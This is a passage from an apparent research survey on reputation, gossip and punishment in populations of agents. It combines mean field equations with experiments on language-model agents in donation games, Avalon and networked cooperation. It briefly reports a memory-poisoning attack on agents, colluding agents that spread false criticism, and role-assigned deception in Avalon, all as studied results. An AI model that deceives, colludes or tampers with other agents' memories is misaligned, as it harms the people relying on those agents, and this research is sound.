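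Public reputations are also robust to gaps in observation. If the observer sees only a share q of donations, the whole right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by q, so the share of good reputations changes more slowly but settles at the same value. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (2025) reports that the incentives don't change either, because a good reputation lasts 1/q times as long, which exactly offsets the lower chance that any one action affects it.

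### When each agent has its own opinion

*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025) calls public assessment "a strong idealization", though a useful reference point. If agents judge for themselves and make separate mistakes, they can disagree about the same agent. The modeller then needs the *image matrix*, whose entry (i, j) is agent i's current opinion of agent j. For 1,000 agents, it has 999,000 entries. One label per agent is enough when reputations are public, because all the entries in a column agree. With private reputations, an agent's state would have to include its whole row of opinions, and the number of states would again be far too large.

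We cannot drop the matrix and track only h, which now stands for the share of good opinions among all the entries. Stern judging shows why. The donor helps if it thinks well of the recipient. The observer approves of help if it also thinks well of the recipient, and of a refusal if it thinks badly of the recipient. So, apart from errors, the observer approves exactly when it agrees with the donor about the recipient.

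Let h₂ be the probability that two randomly chosen agents both think well of a third. They both think badly of the third with probability 1 − 2h + h₂, so they agree with probability 1 − 2h + 2h₂. For a population of discriminators, this gives

- stern judging: dh/dt = e + (1 − 2e)(1 − 2h + 2h₂) − h
- simple standing: dh/dt = 1 − e − (1 − 2e)(h − h₂) − h
- shunning: dh/dt = e + (1 − 2e)h₂ − h
- image scoring: dh/dt = e + (1 − 2e)h − h

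Only image scoring gives a closed equation, because it ignores the observer's opinion of the recipient. The equations for the other three contain h₂, which h does not determine. *We both think you did wrong* (Krellner and Han, 2023) illustrates this with an average reputation of 0.6. If the good opinions are scattered at random over the matrix, two agents agree about a third with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If everybody likes the same 60% of agents and nobody likes the other 40%, two agents always agree.

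These two cases differ by the covariance C from the derivation of the population equation, now taken between two agents' opinions of the same third agent. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki call the share p of agents who think well of agent j the *goodness* of j. In a large population, h is the average of p, and h₂ is the average of p², which equals h² plus the variance of p. Goodness thus plays the same role as the random number p in de Finetti's theorem.

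### One observer or many

The value of h₂ depends on how agents form their opinions. If each donation has a single observer, chosen at random, two agents base their opinions of a third on different donations. Murase and Hilbe (2024), in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, show that these opinions are independent if all agents use the same strategy. So h₂ = h², and the equation is closed again.

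With several strategies, this shortcut fails even for a single observer. Two agents who have never shared opinions will both tend to think badly of a third who always refuses, so their opinions are independent only given the third agent's strategy. Morsky and colleagues therefore add one variable per strategy, the probability that two agents both think well of an agent using that strategy. Their private model has six equations instead of three, but the number still doesn't grow with N.

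If everybody watches each donation, opinions about the donor are correlated because they all concern the same act. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki analyse this case by tracking the whole distribution φ(p) of goodness in the population. Without errors in action, their equation for a large population is

dφ(p)/dt = −φ(p) + ∫ [p′δ(p − C(p′)) + (1 − p′)δ(p − D(p′))] φ(p′) dp′

A donor helps a recipient with goodness p′ with probability p′, because that is the share of agents who think well of the recipient. The donor's own goodness then becomes C(p′) if it helped and D(p′) if it refused, where the functions C and D depend on the assessment rule. The symbol δ places the donor's goodness at exactly that value. This is still a population equation, but an agent's state is now the share of the population that thinks well of it, a number between 0 and 1, instead of one of two labels.

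Under stern judging, suppose that a share p of the agents think well of the recipient. If the donor helps, those agents approve, and the donor's goodness becomes p. If the donor refuses, the other agents approve, and its goodness becomes 1 − p. Either way, the donor's goodness is as far from one half as the recipient's was. Errors of judgement then multiply that distance by 1 − 2e. Since nothing increases this distance, the whole population ends up with a goodness of one half.

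Suppose everybody starts with a perfect reputation and e is 2%. Under the equation, the average reputation falls to 74% after each agent has been the donor about 10 times, and to 51% after 50 times. With public reputations, it would be 98%. Fewer errors slow the decline, but the average still ends at one half as long as e is above zero. By then, opinions are no more informative than coin tosses. In a population of 100, the goodness of individual agents has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, as it would if every opinion were a separate toss.

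The other rules respond differently to private opinions. The equations of Morsky and colleagues for public reputations, of Fujimoto and Ohtsuki for universal observation and of Murase and Hilbe for single observers give the following average reputations among discriminators when e is 2% and nobody makes errors in action:

| Assessment rule | Public | Private, everybody observes | Private, one observer |
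|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Simple standing | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| Shunning | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Stern judging | 98% | 50% | 50% |

Discriminators help exactly those they think well of, so these are also the rates of cooperation. Applied to a population with private opinions, the public equation would be nearly right for simple standing with many observers but off by 48 points for stern judging.

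Under simple standing, the average also hides a few agents with very low goodness. When everybody observes, 96% of the agents have a goodness of 98%, and about 2% have a goodness of only 4%. The agents at 4% have just refused a recipient whom nearly everyone else liked. Most of the remaining agents have a goodness of 94%, because they refused one of the unpopular 2%. Under stern judging, nobody falls as low as 4%, although the average is much lower than under simple standing.

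### Stopping at two numbers

A full distribution is a lot to track if the modeller only wants the rate of cooperation. The modeller could instead write an equation for h₂ and solve it together with the equation for h. But under simple standing with universal observation, the equation for h₂ contains the average of p³, the equation for the average of p³ contains the average of p⁴, and so on without end, so the modeller has to cut the chain off with an approximation.

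Krellner and Han do this by pretending there are only two kinds of agents. A share h of the population is "lucky" and has goodness h + d(1 − h), and the rest are "unlucky" and have goodness h − dh. The average is h for any d. d runs from 0, where opinions are independent, to 1, where everyone agrees, and d² is the correlation between two agents' opinions of the same third agent. Because the two groups are only a device for calculation, the higher averages are approximate.

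They tested the approximation against simulations of 100 agents who all shared one strategy, covering 171 strategies in total. When everybody observed, agreement among conditional cooperators was at least 5 points above the level for independent opinions in 25.2% of cases, so a model with only the average would have used the wrong level of agreement in those cases. With observation rates between 25% and 100%, the two-variable model came within 0.01 of the simulated reputation and agreement in at least 92.7% of cases. With a single observer, it did so in only 72.3%.

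### Gossip and shared ratings

Murase and Hilbe describe agreement by h_G, the probability that one agent thinks well of a third agent given that another does. It equals h₂/h. For independent opinions h_G = h, and for public reputations h_G = 1, so both kinds of model are special cases of one equation. Once h_G is known, h follows from the assessment rule, but the equation doesn't determine h_G, which depends on how agents observe and talk to one another.

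The same two numbers determine whether it pays to discriminate. If opinions are independent, a donor's own view of the recipient carries no information about what observers think, so the donor does best by always helping or by always refusing. Murase and Hilbe prove that no cooperative norm is then evolutionarily stable: some agents who switch to another strategy do at least as well as the rest. Under stern judging, their conditions imply that a donor gains by helping a recipient it thinks well of only if

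h_G > 1/2 + c/(2b(1 − 2e))

When the benefit is twice the cost and e = 2%, stern judging is stable only if h_G exceeds 76%. Under universal observation, h_G is 50%, so stern judging is unstable however large the benefit is.

Gossip can raise h_G. In a model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, which Murase and Hilbe include in their framework, agents repeatedly copy one another's opinions between rounds of observation. The amount of gossip τ determines agreement:

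1 − h_G = (1 − h)e^(−τ)

Here e is the base of natural logarithms. This relation closes the equation for h again, with τ as the only new parameter. For stern judging with 2% errors, the average reputation is 50% without gossip, 78% at τ = 0.5, 94% at τ = 1 and 98% at τ = 3. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025) uses a similar gossip process to study norms taken from language models.

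But these values of τ require a lot of copying. Two agents' opinions of a third match once one copies the other, and each act of copying involves a given pair with probability 2/(N(N − 1)). To reach τ = 1, each agent must therefore overwrite its opinion of every other agent about N/2 times, which is 500 times in a population of 1,000. Murase and Hilbe likewise expect opinions to be harder to align in larger groups. If all agents instead copy the same record, one overwrite each produces complete agreement.

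Agents could also average their opinions instead of copying them. Mun, Le and Baek (2024), in *Making public reputation out of private assessments*, let opinions and help take any value between 0 and 1. The image matrix can deviate from its equilibrium in N² independent directions. If every agent replaces its opinion of each agent with the population's average, only N remain, one for each agent's reputation. If agents give some weight to their own opinions, each round of averaging reduces their disagreement but doesn't remove it.

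Averaging makes the description smaller, but it does not restore the high reputations of the public model. If everyone uses the graded form of stern judging and all opinions equal m, the next opinion is 1 − 2m + 2m², so a small shortfall below 1 almost doubles in the next round. The population drifts to m = 1/2, where everyone considers everyone else half good. Mun and colleagues find that, of the eight classic norms that sustain cooperation with public reputations, only four keep it stable against errors with averaging, and stern judging is not among them.

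### When only some agents observe

In the more realistic case between a single observer and universal observation, each agent sees a given donation with probability q. Agents who miss it keep their old opinion of the donor. In a large population, the donor's goodness then changes from p to (1 − q)p + qC(p′) if it helps a recipient with goodness p′, and to (1 − q)p + qD(p′) if it refuses.

Under stern judging, goodness still tends to one half. The donor's new goodness is a weighted average of its old value and a value closer to one half than the recipient's, so the average distance from one half shrinks for any q above zero.

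For the other rules, the calculation is harder because the result depends on the old goodness of both agents. With universal observation, Fujimoto and Ohtsuki could find the equilibrium as a list of peaks, each following from an earlier one. With partial observation, every pair of peaks can produce new ones. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki leave this case to future work, and Krellner and Han doubt that the method can handle it. Murase and Hilbe obtain h and h_G for partial observation from simulations. The two-group approximation gives good estimates but not an exact solution.

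When agents judge by different norms, the equations need more variables, because two observers can disagree about a donor without either making a mistake. For two norms and graded opinions, Mun and colleagues track four averages, one for the opinion that each norm's followers hold of each group. The number of averages grows with the square of the number of norms but not with the number of agents, so the equations remain manageable if many agents share a few norms. If each agent has its own norm, there are as many averages as entries in the image matrix.

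## Experiments on reputation among language-model agents

The equations for reputations assume a specified assessment rule. With language-model agents, nobody writes the rule down, and the model simply reads a description of what happened and judges it. To predict reputations in such a population, a modeller first has to find out which rule the models apply and whether they all apply the same one.

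### How language models judge a donor

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* reports the verdicts of 21 models on 43,200 short scenes. In each scene, one person helps or refuses to help another, for example with money or food. The prompt also states the model's earlier opinion of the second person, and the model calls the first person good or bad. The scenes are about people, so the same models might judge AI agents differently.

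All the models except Llama 2 7B broadly judged it good to help good recipients and bad to refuse them. Judgments about bad recipients varied more. Most models judged it good to help them, and their judgments of refusal fell between image scoring and simple standing. Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 8B mixed image scoring with shunning, Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Grok 2 followed no consistent rule. In most model families, the newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing. These models date from early 2025 or before, so a modeller would have to repeat the measurement for a population built today.

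The study then put the measured rules into an evolutionary model of 100 agents who copy strategies that earn more, where help gives the recipient five times what the helper gives up. With public reputations, cooperation was about 96% for rules near stern judging, 75% near simple standing, 51% near image scoring and 24% near shunning. With private opinions, the rule of Llama 3.3 70B led to almost no cooperation, while that of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is close to image scoring, still sustained a moderate level. Stern judging therefore fails to sustain cooperation with private opinions in this model too, even though the agents can change strategy. No language model played in these simulations, so they show what the rules imply in theory but do not test the theory.

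Nearly all the models also judged donors differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested, and the context of the scene had an even larger effect. Two agents that behave identically could therefore get different reputations because of their names. A modeller could account for this by sorting the names into a few classes.

Instructions can also change the rule. When the prompt added that the verdict might influence others and that the goal was to maximize cooperation, all the models tested this way moved towards image scoring. Image scoring keeps the equation for private opinions closed, so one line in a prompt may determine how many variables the modeller needs.

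### Gossip in a donation game

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, had language-model agents judge one another while playing the donation game. The agents alternate between donating and receiving, and no pair meets twice. After each donation, the recipient posts a message about the donor to a public log, in one of five tones that range from praise to harsh criticism. Before deciding, a donor sees the recipient's name and the log. Agents therefore learn about others' interactions from the recipients, who are free to lie, whereas an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) provided such information centrally.

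In the control, the agents still have names but there are no messages. A name is useless there, because nobody meets the same partner again. Each agent donated about four times per run and was the recipient about as often, which implies at least nine agents if no pair met twice. The table gives the share of donors who helped, averaged over five runs:

| Model | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
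| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The effect is large, but a high rate of help does not show that donors distinguish between recipients. The prompt also warns donors that the recipient will publish a message about them, which may affect how others treat them. A donor might therefore help every recipient because it expects to be judged. If everybody helps, as in the runs with DeepSeek's reasoning mode, nobody has a bad record to respond to. An equation that does not distinguish individuals could describe such a population.

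A further test by Zhu and colleagues gives better evidence of identity tracking. They added an agent that always refused and never posted messages, and the other agents helped it less as its refusals accumulated. In another test, two agents always refused, praised each other and spread false criticism of the rest. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than this pair, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to agents checking the log against their own experience.

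Results also differed between runs, which the averages don't show. For Qwen3-235B, the standard error over the five runs is 24 percentage points, about as large as it can be with an average of 69%. Nearly everybody must therefore have helped in some runs and almost nobody in others. A forecast of 69% would not match any of the runs, just as it wouldn't if a single coin toss decided whether everybody helped.

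A population equation could still represent this if it had two stable resting points, as in the naming game. Zhu and colleagues prove that the donation game with messages has at least two equilibria if it goes on indefinitely and

γ ≥ c/b

where γ is the weight of the next round's payoff relative to this round's. In one equilibrium, donors help every recipient without a reported refusal. A donor then pays c now and receives b in the next round, so helping pays if γb is at least c. In the other, everybody always refuses. The main runs used γ = 0.99. If the game has a known last round, only refusal is an equilibrium, and the reasoning models mostly refused in that version even with messages, whereas some of the chat models kept helping.

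The form of the messages also affects cooperation. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the text with a signal of 0 or 1 and did not tell the agents what the digits meant, cooperation dropped sharply. Even when the digits had an agreed meaning, several models cooperated less than they did with text. Yet the one-label equations for public reputations require this kind of signal. A log of free text does not provide a short list of states, and two agents can draw different conclusions from the same message, so giving everybody the same log does not guarantee that they hold the same opinion.

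### Reputation that decides who meets whom

In that experiment, a bad reputation affects how others treat an agent but not how often it meets them. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents RepuNet, a system in which reputation affects both. Each agent keeps a short description and a score between −1 and 1 for every peer it has met or heard about. After each meeting, it also decides whether to keep a link to the other agent, and these links determine whom it can meet later. Gossip can make an agent drop a link, but agents form new links only after meeting.

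Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a resource-sharing scenario and an investment game. Cooperation persisted in all three with RepuNet and collapsed without it. Agents with good reputations formed lasting clusters and shut out those who exploited others. Removing any single component reduced cooperation and sometimes made it collapse, so the comparison with and without RepuNet measures the joint effect of opinions, gossip and links.

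A population equation that contains only the shares of helpers and refusers cannot predict which behavior will spread, because the outcome also depends on which agents are linked. Suppose that half of the agents always help, half always refuse, and each agent in an encounter can help the other. Under random matching, a helper earns b/2 − c per encounter on average and a refuser earns b/2. If agents copy whoever earns more, helping dies out, because refusers earn c more. If helpers have instead cut all their links to refusers, a helper earns b − c and a refuser earns nothing, so helping spreads from the same starting shares.

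### Repeated games of Avalon

Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, studied reputation among five GPT-5.1 agents that played 50 consecutive games of *The Resistance: Avalon* together. In each game, three good players try to complete missions, while two evil players, who each know that the other is evil, secretly try to sabotage them. A leader proposes a team for each mission, and everybody votes on it. The agents keep the same names throughout, but roles are assigned at random in each game. After each game, the agents learn everyone's role and write observations about one another, which they receive in later games.

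The agents used these notes in their discussions, referring to earlier games 105 times, for instance to recommend a pair that had played cautiously. Ellawela also counted the positive words about each player in the notes from the first 20 games. In the remaining 30 games, the two most praised players joined approved teams 150 times and the two least praised joined 103 times, so the most praised joined 46% more often. The difference was 38% when leaders' picks of themselves were excluded.

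These figures are correlational and come only from games with memory. The five players run on the same model, so their different treatment could come from the notes, but also from their names or their place in the list of players. A model that tends to pick the first name on a list would favour the same player in every game, even without memory. Ellawela also ran games without memory, but compared them with the memory games only by who won. In 60 games of each kind, with groups of five to ten, evil won 48 without memory and 40 with it. Chance could easily produce such a difference, and the five-player games showed no difference.

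The agents' notes about a player also depended on that player's role. They described one player, Bob, as "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. The agents already knew the roles when they wrote the notes, so they may have fitted the description to the role. If the agents hold a separate opinion of each player for each side, the image matrix doubles from 20 entries to 40. Because roles are random, a player's side in past games carries no information about its side in the current one. In game 35, one agent warned the others against inferring a player's current side from its past ones.

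### Agents that learn to use reputations

It is hard to tell which parts of a prompt affect a language model's decision. Two further studies from 2026 used reinforcement learners, programs that adjust their behaviour to earn more reward. The experimenters specified exactly what information each learner received.

Wu (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, had 15 learners play a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, the program divided them at random into three tables of five, and each learner picked one action for its whole table. Learners formed opinions of those they observed and averaged them with the opinions of others within a certain distance. Before choosing, a learner saw its own reputation and its opinions of its four tablemates, sorted from lowest to highest. Because of the sorting, it knew that someone at the table had a bad reputation, but not who. The learners cooperated in about 95% of rounds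 with reputations, but learned to defect without them. How far the opinions spread made little difference.

The control differs in more than information, however, because Wu adds each learner's own reputation, a number between −1 and 1, to its reward. With Wu's payoffs, defection earns 1 more per round than cooperation, whatever the others do. Among cooperators, a learner that switches permanently to defection therefore gains 1 per round in payoff but loses up to 2 in reputation bonus. Cooperation would earn more reward even if every learner ignored the others' reputations, so the 95% is not evidence that learners took those reputations into account.

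Wu's second game, Harvest, gives more direct evidence. Ten learners gather apples that grow back only where some are left, and they can fire a beam that removes another learner from play for a while. Each learner sees the others in yellow or red, depending on its opinion of them, so a learner's colour works like a public reputation as long as most observers see the same one. The average harvest was more than 110 apples per learner with reputations and about 50 without them. The learners also aimed the beam at those with bad reputations more consistently when everybody shared opinions than when they shared them only locally or not at all. Part of this may again reflect the bonus, since firing at a learner in good standing damages the shooter's own reputation.

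Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, placed a single learner in a population whose other members follow fixed rules, either simple standing or stern judging. The game is a donation game in which a donor can give any amount between 0 and 1. Write θ for the settings that determine how much the learner gives, s for its reputation and πⱼ(s) for the amount that agent j gives to a recipient with that reputation. The learner's settings affect what it receives from j only through its reputation:

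dπⱼ(s)/dθ = πⱼ′(s) · ds/dθ

Lin and colleagues fit a model of each πⱼ to public observations and compute this product directly, along with the effects on other agents' reputations. Their learner reached 99% of the reference value for full cooperation. Standard methods learn from sampled rewards alone. In every setting where the best policy depends on the recipient, they ended up giving everyone the same amount.

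The same formula shows that if a mean field game leaves reputation out of a player's state, nothing the player gives can affect what it receives, so its best response is to give nothing. If the state includes reputation, giving benefits the player again, because it changes the player's reputation while the others' rule for treating a given reputation stays fixed. The model still omits the player's influence on others' reputations, but in a large population the player has little effect on any one of them.

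### Conditional behaviour and the accuracy of the equation

Together, the experiments give good evidence that language-model agents act on records of named others when they have them. They do not show that this makes a population equation fail, because they compare populations with and without reputations rather than observed shares with the equation's forecasts. Flint and colleagues made such a forecast for the naming game by first measuring the agents' policy, and the same approach could work for the donation game.

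The equation might pass this test even if the agents discriminate strongly. Suppose 10% of the agents always refuse to help, and the others know who they are and help everyone except them. Each agent's treatment depends entirely on its record, yet two labels are enough to predict that 81% of random encounters lead to help. The equation would be less reliable if opinions differed between observers, if the same pairs kept meeting, or if agents chose partners by reputation.

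Zhu and colleagues' control also removes both the log's evidence about a particular recipient and its evidence about how common refusal is. An anonymous agent could use the second kind. If an experimenter shuffled only the names in the messages, the log would keep the general information but lose the information about individuals. The difference in agents' behavior between the shuffled log and the real one would measure their response to particular others.

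### The persistent-identity objection

In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that reputation cannot work among language-model agents outside such controlled settings. Reputation requires that the same agent stand behind a name over time and that a bad record give this agent a reason to change. But a language-model agent consists of a model, a prompt, a memory and a set of tools, and its operator can replace any of them without changing the name. Outsiders can also tamper with the memory. One attack that Hu and colleagues cite inserted false memories in 98.2% of attempts. The model's weights do not change as it is used, so a penalty has no lasting effect on them. An operator can also delete an agent with a bad record and start an identical copy within seconds.

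Hu and colleagues apply this argument to RepuNet. They think RepuNet works because the simulation keeps identities and configurations fixed and excludes adversaries. The donation game, Avalon and *Gossip Agents* also use fixed names.

The threat of a bad record can influence an agent that learns nothing from being punished, as long as its operator keeps giving it a goal such as maximizing its long-term payoff. In the donation game, six of the eight models never helped without messages, but helped in 69% to 100% of cases with them. At each decision, the prompt gave the agent that goal and told it that a permanent record would follow, which was enough to change its behavior without changing its weights. The other agents can also protect themselves from an agent that never improves, as they did when they stopped helping the one that always refused.

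Zhu and colleagues' tests with liars and colluders also partly address the point about adversaries. But each agent kept its name and model throughout a run, so the tests do not cover an operator who swaps the model behind a trusted name or starts again under a new name.

Swapping an agent's model would not make the population anonymous, though. If a seller's agent gets a worse model overnight, buyers' agents will keep responding to that seller's name and its now misleading ratings until they notice the change. Hu and colleagues' objection is therefore more a reason not to rely on reputation than a reason to doubt that agents rely on it.

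### What cheap new names would do to anonymity

New names can remove the records that agents would act on. Suppose a new name costs k and donors help newcomers. A donor that refuses to help saves c and gets a bad record, but it can then replace its name for k, so refusing leaves it better off whenever k is less than c. If names are free, nobody needs to keep a bad record, and every name in use is either new or clean. Donors then have no reason to treat any of them differently, so the population is anonymous in practice and its members no longer have a selfish reason to help.

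Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Friedman and Resnick that, when agents can change names freely, cooperation is possible only if newcomers are treated worse at first. In the donation game, donors could refuse newcomers until they have helped once. An agent that refuses to donate and changes its name then saves c but misses the next donation, which is worth b. Since b is larger than c, the agent ends up worse off. The rule also disadvantages honest newcomers, who have to help before anyone helps them. Donors distinguish only between new and established names, so a population equation with one extra label per agent is enough.

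As a safeguard, Hu and colleagues propose tying an agent's identity to its configuration, so that any change to its model, prompt, tools or memory resets its reputation. Taken literally, this would prevent agents that update their memory after every encounter from ever building a reputation, and a population of them would be anonymous again. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that how finely to define identity is an open question.

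When new names are easy to create, one operator can also use many at the same time, which is known as a Sybil attack. Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Cheng and Friedman that no reputation function can treat all names symmetrically, withstand such attacks and still be informative. A platform that wants reliable ratings therefore has to give some raters special status, and then relabelling the raters changes the ratings.

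Without such protection, the shares can be misleading. If one operator controls 300 of 1,000 names, counting names gives 1,000 agents, but there are only 701 independent decision-makers. The operator can change 30% of the population at once, so asymptotic independence fails even if every agent treats all names alike.

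## Punishment of individual agents and the infinite-population limit

Agents that can see who broke a rule can punish the offender, and the threat of punishment can sustain behaviour that none of them would otherwise choose. In a mean field game, which has infinitely many players, one offender is a zero share of the population. Players who respond only to population shares cannot notice the offender, so they cannot punish it. A large finite population can therefore have equilibria that disappear in the limit.

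### From the limit to the finite game, and back

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A *mean field equilibrium* is the counterpart for infinitely many players. It is a strategy that is a best response to the path the population takes when everybody uses that strategy.

Fischer (2014), in *On the connection between symmetric N-player games and mean field games*, distinguishes two ways of relating these games. A modeller can start from a mean field equilibrium and ask whether it is nearly an equilibrium of the N-player game. This is useful because the equilibria of a large finite game are usually too hard to compute directly. Or the modeller can start from the equilibria of the finite games and ask whether they approach a mean field equilibrium as N grows. The answer shows which equilibria a mean field game can capture.

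Laurière's result connects the limit to the finite game: a player gains little by deviating from the mean field strategy if everybody else uses it. Cohen and Zell (2024), in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibria of Finite-State Ergodic Markovian Mean Field Games*, bound this gain for N players who move between a finite number of states and minimise their long-run average cost. The gain is at most C/√N, where C does not depend on N, even if the deviator sees every other player's state. The others respond only to their own state and to a path, computed in advance, of the share of players in each state, so the deviator cannot change their behaviour. It can only exploit the gap between the actual and computed shares, which is of order 1/√N.

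But the population may also have other equilibria, in which players do react to a deviator.

### A prisoner's dilemma that one defection ends

Doncel, Gast and Gaujal (2019), in *Discrete Mean Field Games*, give a simple example. Each player is in state C (cooperate) or D (defect) and pays the average cost of meeting a random member of the population. The table gives the player's own cost:

| Own state | Other player in C | Other player in D |
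|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 2 |

Let m_C and m_D be the shares of the population in the cooperating state C and the defecting state D. Per unit of time, a cooperator's cost is m_C + 3m_D and a defector's is 2m_D. Because the shares add up to 1, a cooperator's cost is always higher by 1. In the only mean field equilibrium, everybody chooses D, and once all are in D, each has a cost of 2. If everybody cooperated, each would have a cost of 1.

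Now take a large but finite number of players. Each gets to choose a new state about once per unit of time, and all of them follow this strategy: choose C if every player is in C, and D otherwise. A cost that arises after time t counts with weight e^(−ρt), so a small ρ means patient players. If everybody starts in C and sticks to the strategy, each player's total cost is 1/ρ. If one player switches to D, the others follow as they get to choose, and the share of defectors grows roughly as 1 − e^(−t). The deviator's total cost is then about

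∫ 2(1 − e^(−t))e^(−ρt) dt = 2/(ρ(ρ + 1))

This is more than 1/ρ whenever ρ is less than 1. For ρ = 0.1, deviating costs about 18.2 and cooperating costs 10, so universal cooperation is an equilibrium.

With infinitely many players, a single defector leaves m_C at exactly 1, so nobody reacts. Defecting lowers the player's cost per unit of time from 1 to 0, and cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. The cost per unit of time is therefore 1 in the finite equilibrium for every large N, but 2 in the mean field equilibrium, and the gap does not shrink as N grows.

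This strategy depends only on the share of cooperators, so it is anonymous and doesn't track identities. It punishes everybody rather than just the deviator. The limit fails because the strategy is discontinuous, with players cooperating at m_C = 1 but defecting at m_C = 0.999. The majority rule was also discontinuous, since one agent's switch could change everyone's choice. Doncel and colleagues note that continuity is critical for convergence.

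Such a strategy is also fragile. If each of 1,000 players were independently in D by accident 1% of the time, the probability that all of them were in C at a given moment would be only about 0.00004.

### Why the folk theorem does not carry over

The example is one of many covered by the *folk theorem* for repeated games. According to this theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible outcome that is better for them than repeating the equilibrium of the one-round game, by threatening to return to that equilibrium if anybody deviates.

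Doncel and colleagues show what happens to these equilibria in the limit, using a game in which all players move at once in every round. Written as rewards, each player gets 2 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, and a lone defector among very many cooperators gets nearly 3. Suppose everybody defects for k rounds, then cooperates for as long as all the others have kept to this pattern, and defects forever once somebody has not. If the next round counts γ times as much as the current one, the average reward is

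1 + γᵏ

For γ = 0.9, this is 2 for k = 0, about 1.59 for k = 5 and about 1.12 for k = 20. Each k gives a different equilibrium. A player who defects when it should cooperate gains less than 1 in that round and then loses 1 in every later round, so the threat deters defection for every N of at least 3 if γ is at least one half. But with infinitely many players, a player can defect throughout without anybody noticing and earn 1 + 2γᵏ, so none of these equilibria survives.

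A known last round doesn't solve the problem either. It rules out cooperation in the original prisoner's dilemma, because everybody defects at the end, therefore also just before it, and so on back to the start. But Doncel and colleagues add a third action, P, for punishment. If everybody plays P, each player's cost is 3, and anybody who switches to another action has a cost of 4, so the threat of punishment stays credible until the end. In the finite game, players can then cooperate for a while, defect until the end, and use P only if somebody deviates early. The mean field game has only two equilibria, everybody always defecting and everybody always punishing, and both have higher costs than the finite-game equilibrium with cooperation.

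Convergence does hold for what Doncel and colleagues call *local strategies*, in which a player's choice depends only on its own state and the time. If the transition rates and costs vary smoothly enough with the shares, any sequence of ever better approximate equilibria in local strategies has convergent subsequences, and their limits are mean field equilibria. A player with a local strategy can anticipate the population's path because it knows the time, but it cannot respond to what the other players actually do. This restriction rules out punishment, along with many harmless responses to the shares.

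### Punishing only the offender

Punishment can still work in the infinite-population limit if it targets the individual offender instead of acting through the population shares. Suppose players with the same costs meet in random pairs, once per unit of time on average, and choose C or D separately for each partner. A player who defects against an unmarked partner gets a permanent mark that everyone can see. All players cooperate with unmarked partners and defect against marked ones.

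A player who defects once gains 1 in that encounter. Every partner then defects against it, so it loses at least 2 instead of 1 each time, which adds up to an extra discounted loss of 1/ρ. When ρ is below 1, this loss exceeds the gain, and the calculation does not depend on N. Punishing is also in the punisher's interest, since it loses 2 by defecting against a marked partner and 3 by cooperating.

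The mark is a public reputation. Like giving in the donation game, cooperation in the mean field game can benefit a player only if the player's state includes its reputation. The modeller's choice of states therefore determines whether the infinite-population limit includes the punishment.

### Players who see only positions

In these examples, players can easily see a defection. Cardaliaguet and Rainer's *An example of multiple mean field limits in ergodic differential games* (2019) shows that punishment can work even when players see only the noisy results of one another's choices.

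The N players move in a space without edges, such as a circle. Each player chooses its velocity, and random noise also moves it. Players see everybody's past and present positions, but not the chosen velocities. Each player wants to minimize the long-run average of two costs, L and F. L depends on the player's own position and velocity, while F depends only on how the other players are distributed. For example, F could represent smog that gets worse when the others crowd together.

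A player's own position has no effect on the F it pays. In the mean field game everybody therefore minimizes L and ignores F, which leaves a single equilibrium. Call its average cost e_MFG. A planner who directed all players could take the smog into account and reach a lower cost, e_min. At the other extreme, e_max is the lowest possible average of L plus the highest possible value of F. Unless F is constant,

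e_min < e_MFG ≤ e_max

Cardaliaguet and Rainer prove that for every cost from e_min up to, but not including, e_max, the finite games have symmetric approximate equilibria whose costs converge to it. The possible gain from deviating can be made as small as one likes.

To sustain a given cost, the players agree on a rule of movement that produces this cost on average and under which each player spends a known share of its time in each place. After a long initial period, everybody compares each player's record of time spent with these shares. If any single record is too far off, all players switch forever to a movement that pushes F close to its maximum.

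A deviator who stays within the tolerance cannot reduce L by much, because the agreed movement has the lowest L of any that divides time among those places in the same way. One who exceeds the tolerance faces a nearly maximal F forever, and any earlier gain has no effect on the long-run average. Noise might also trigger the punishment by mistake, but the time shares of a player who follows the rule converge to the agreed ones, so false alarms are rare if the initial period is long enough. The required length depends on N, since any one of the N records can trigger the punishment.

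The strategies treat all players alike, yet they require identity tracking. To compute how one player has spent its time, the others must know which of today's positions belongs to the player they saw somewhere yesterday. Shuffling the names at every moment would make this computation impossible, even though the distribution of positions would stay the same.

The equilibria above e_MFG are worse for every player than the mean field equilibrium. Players can keep one another in a bad equilibrium by threatening something worse, so a forecast based on the infinite-population limit can be too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

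### Why a fixed end can restore convergence

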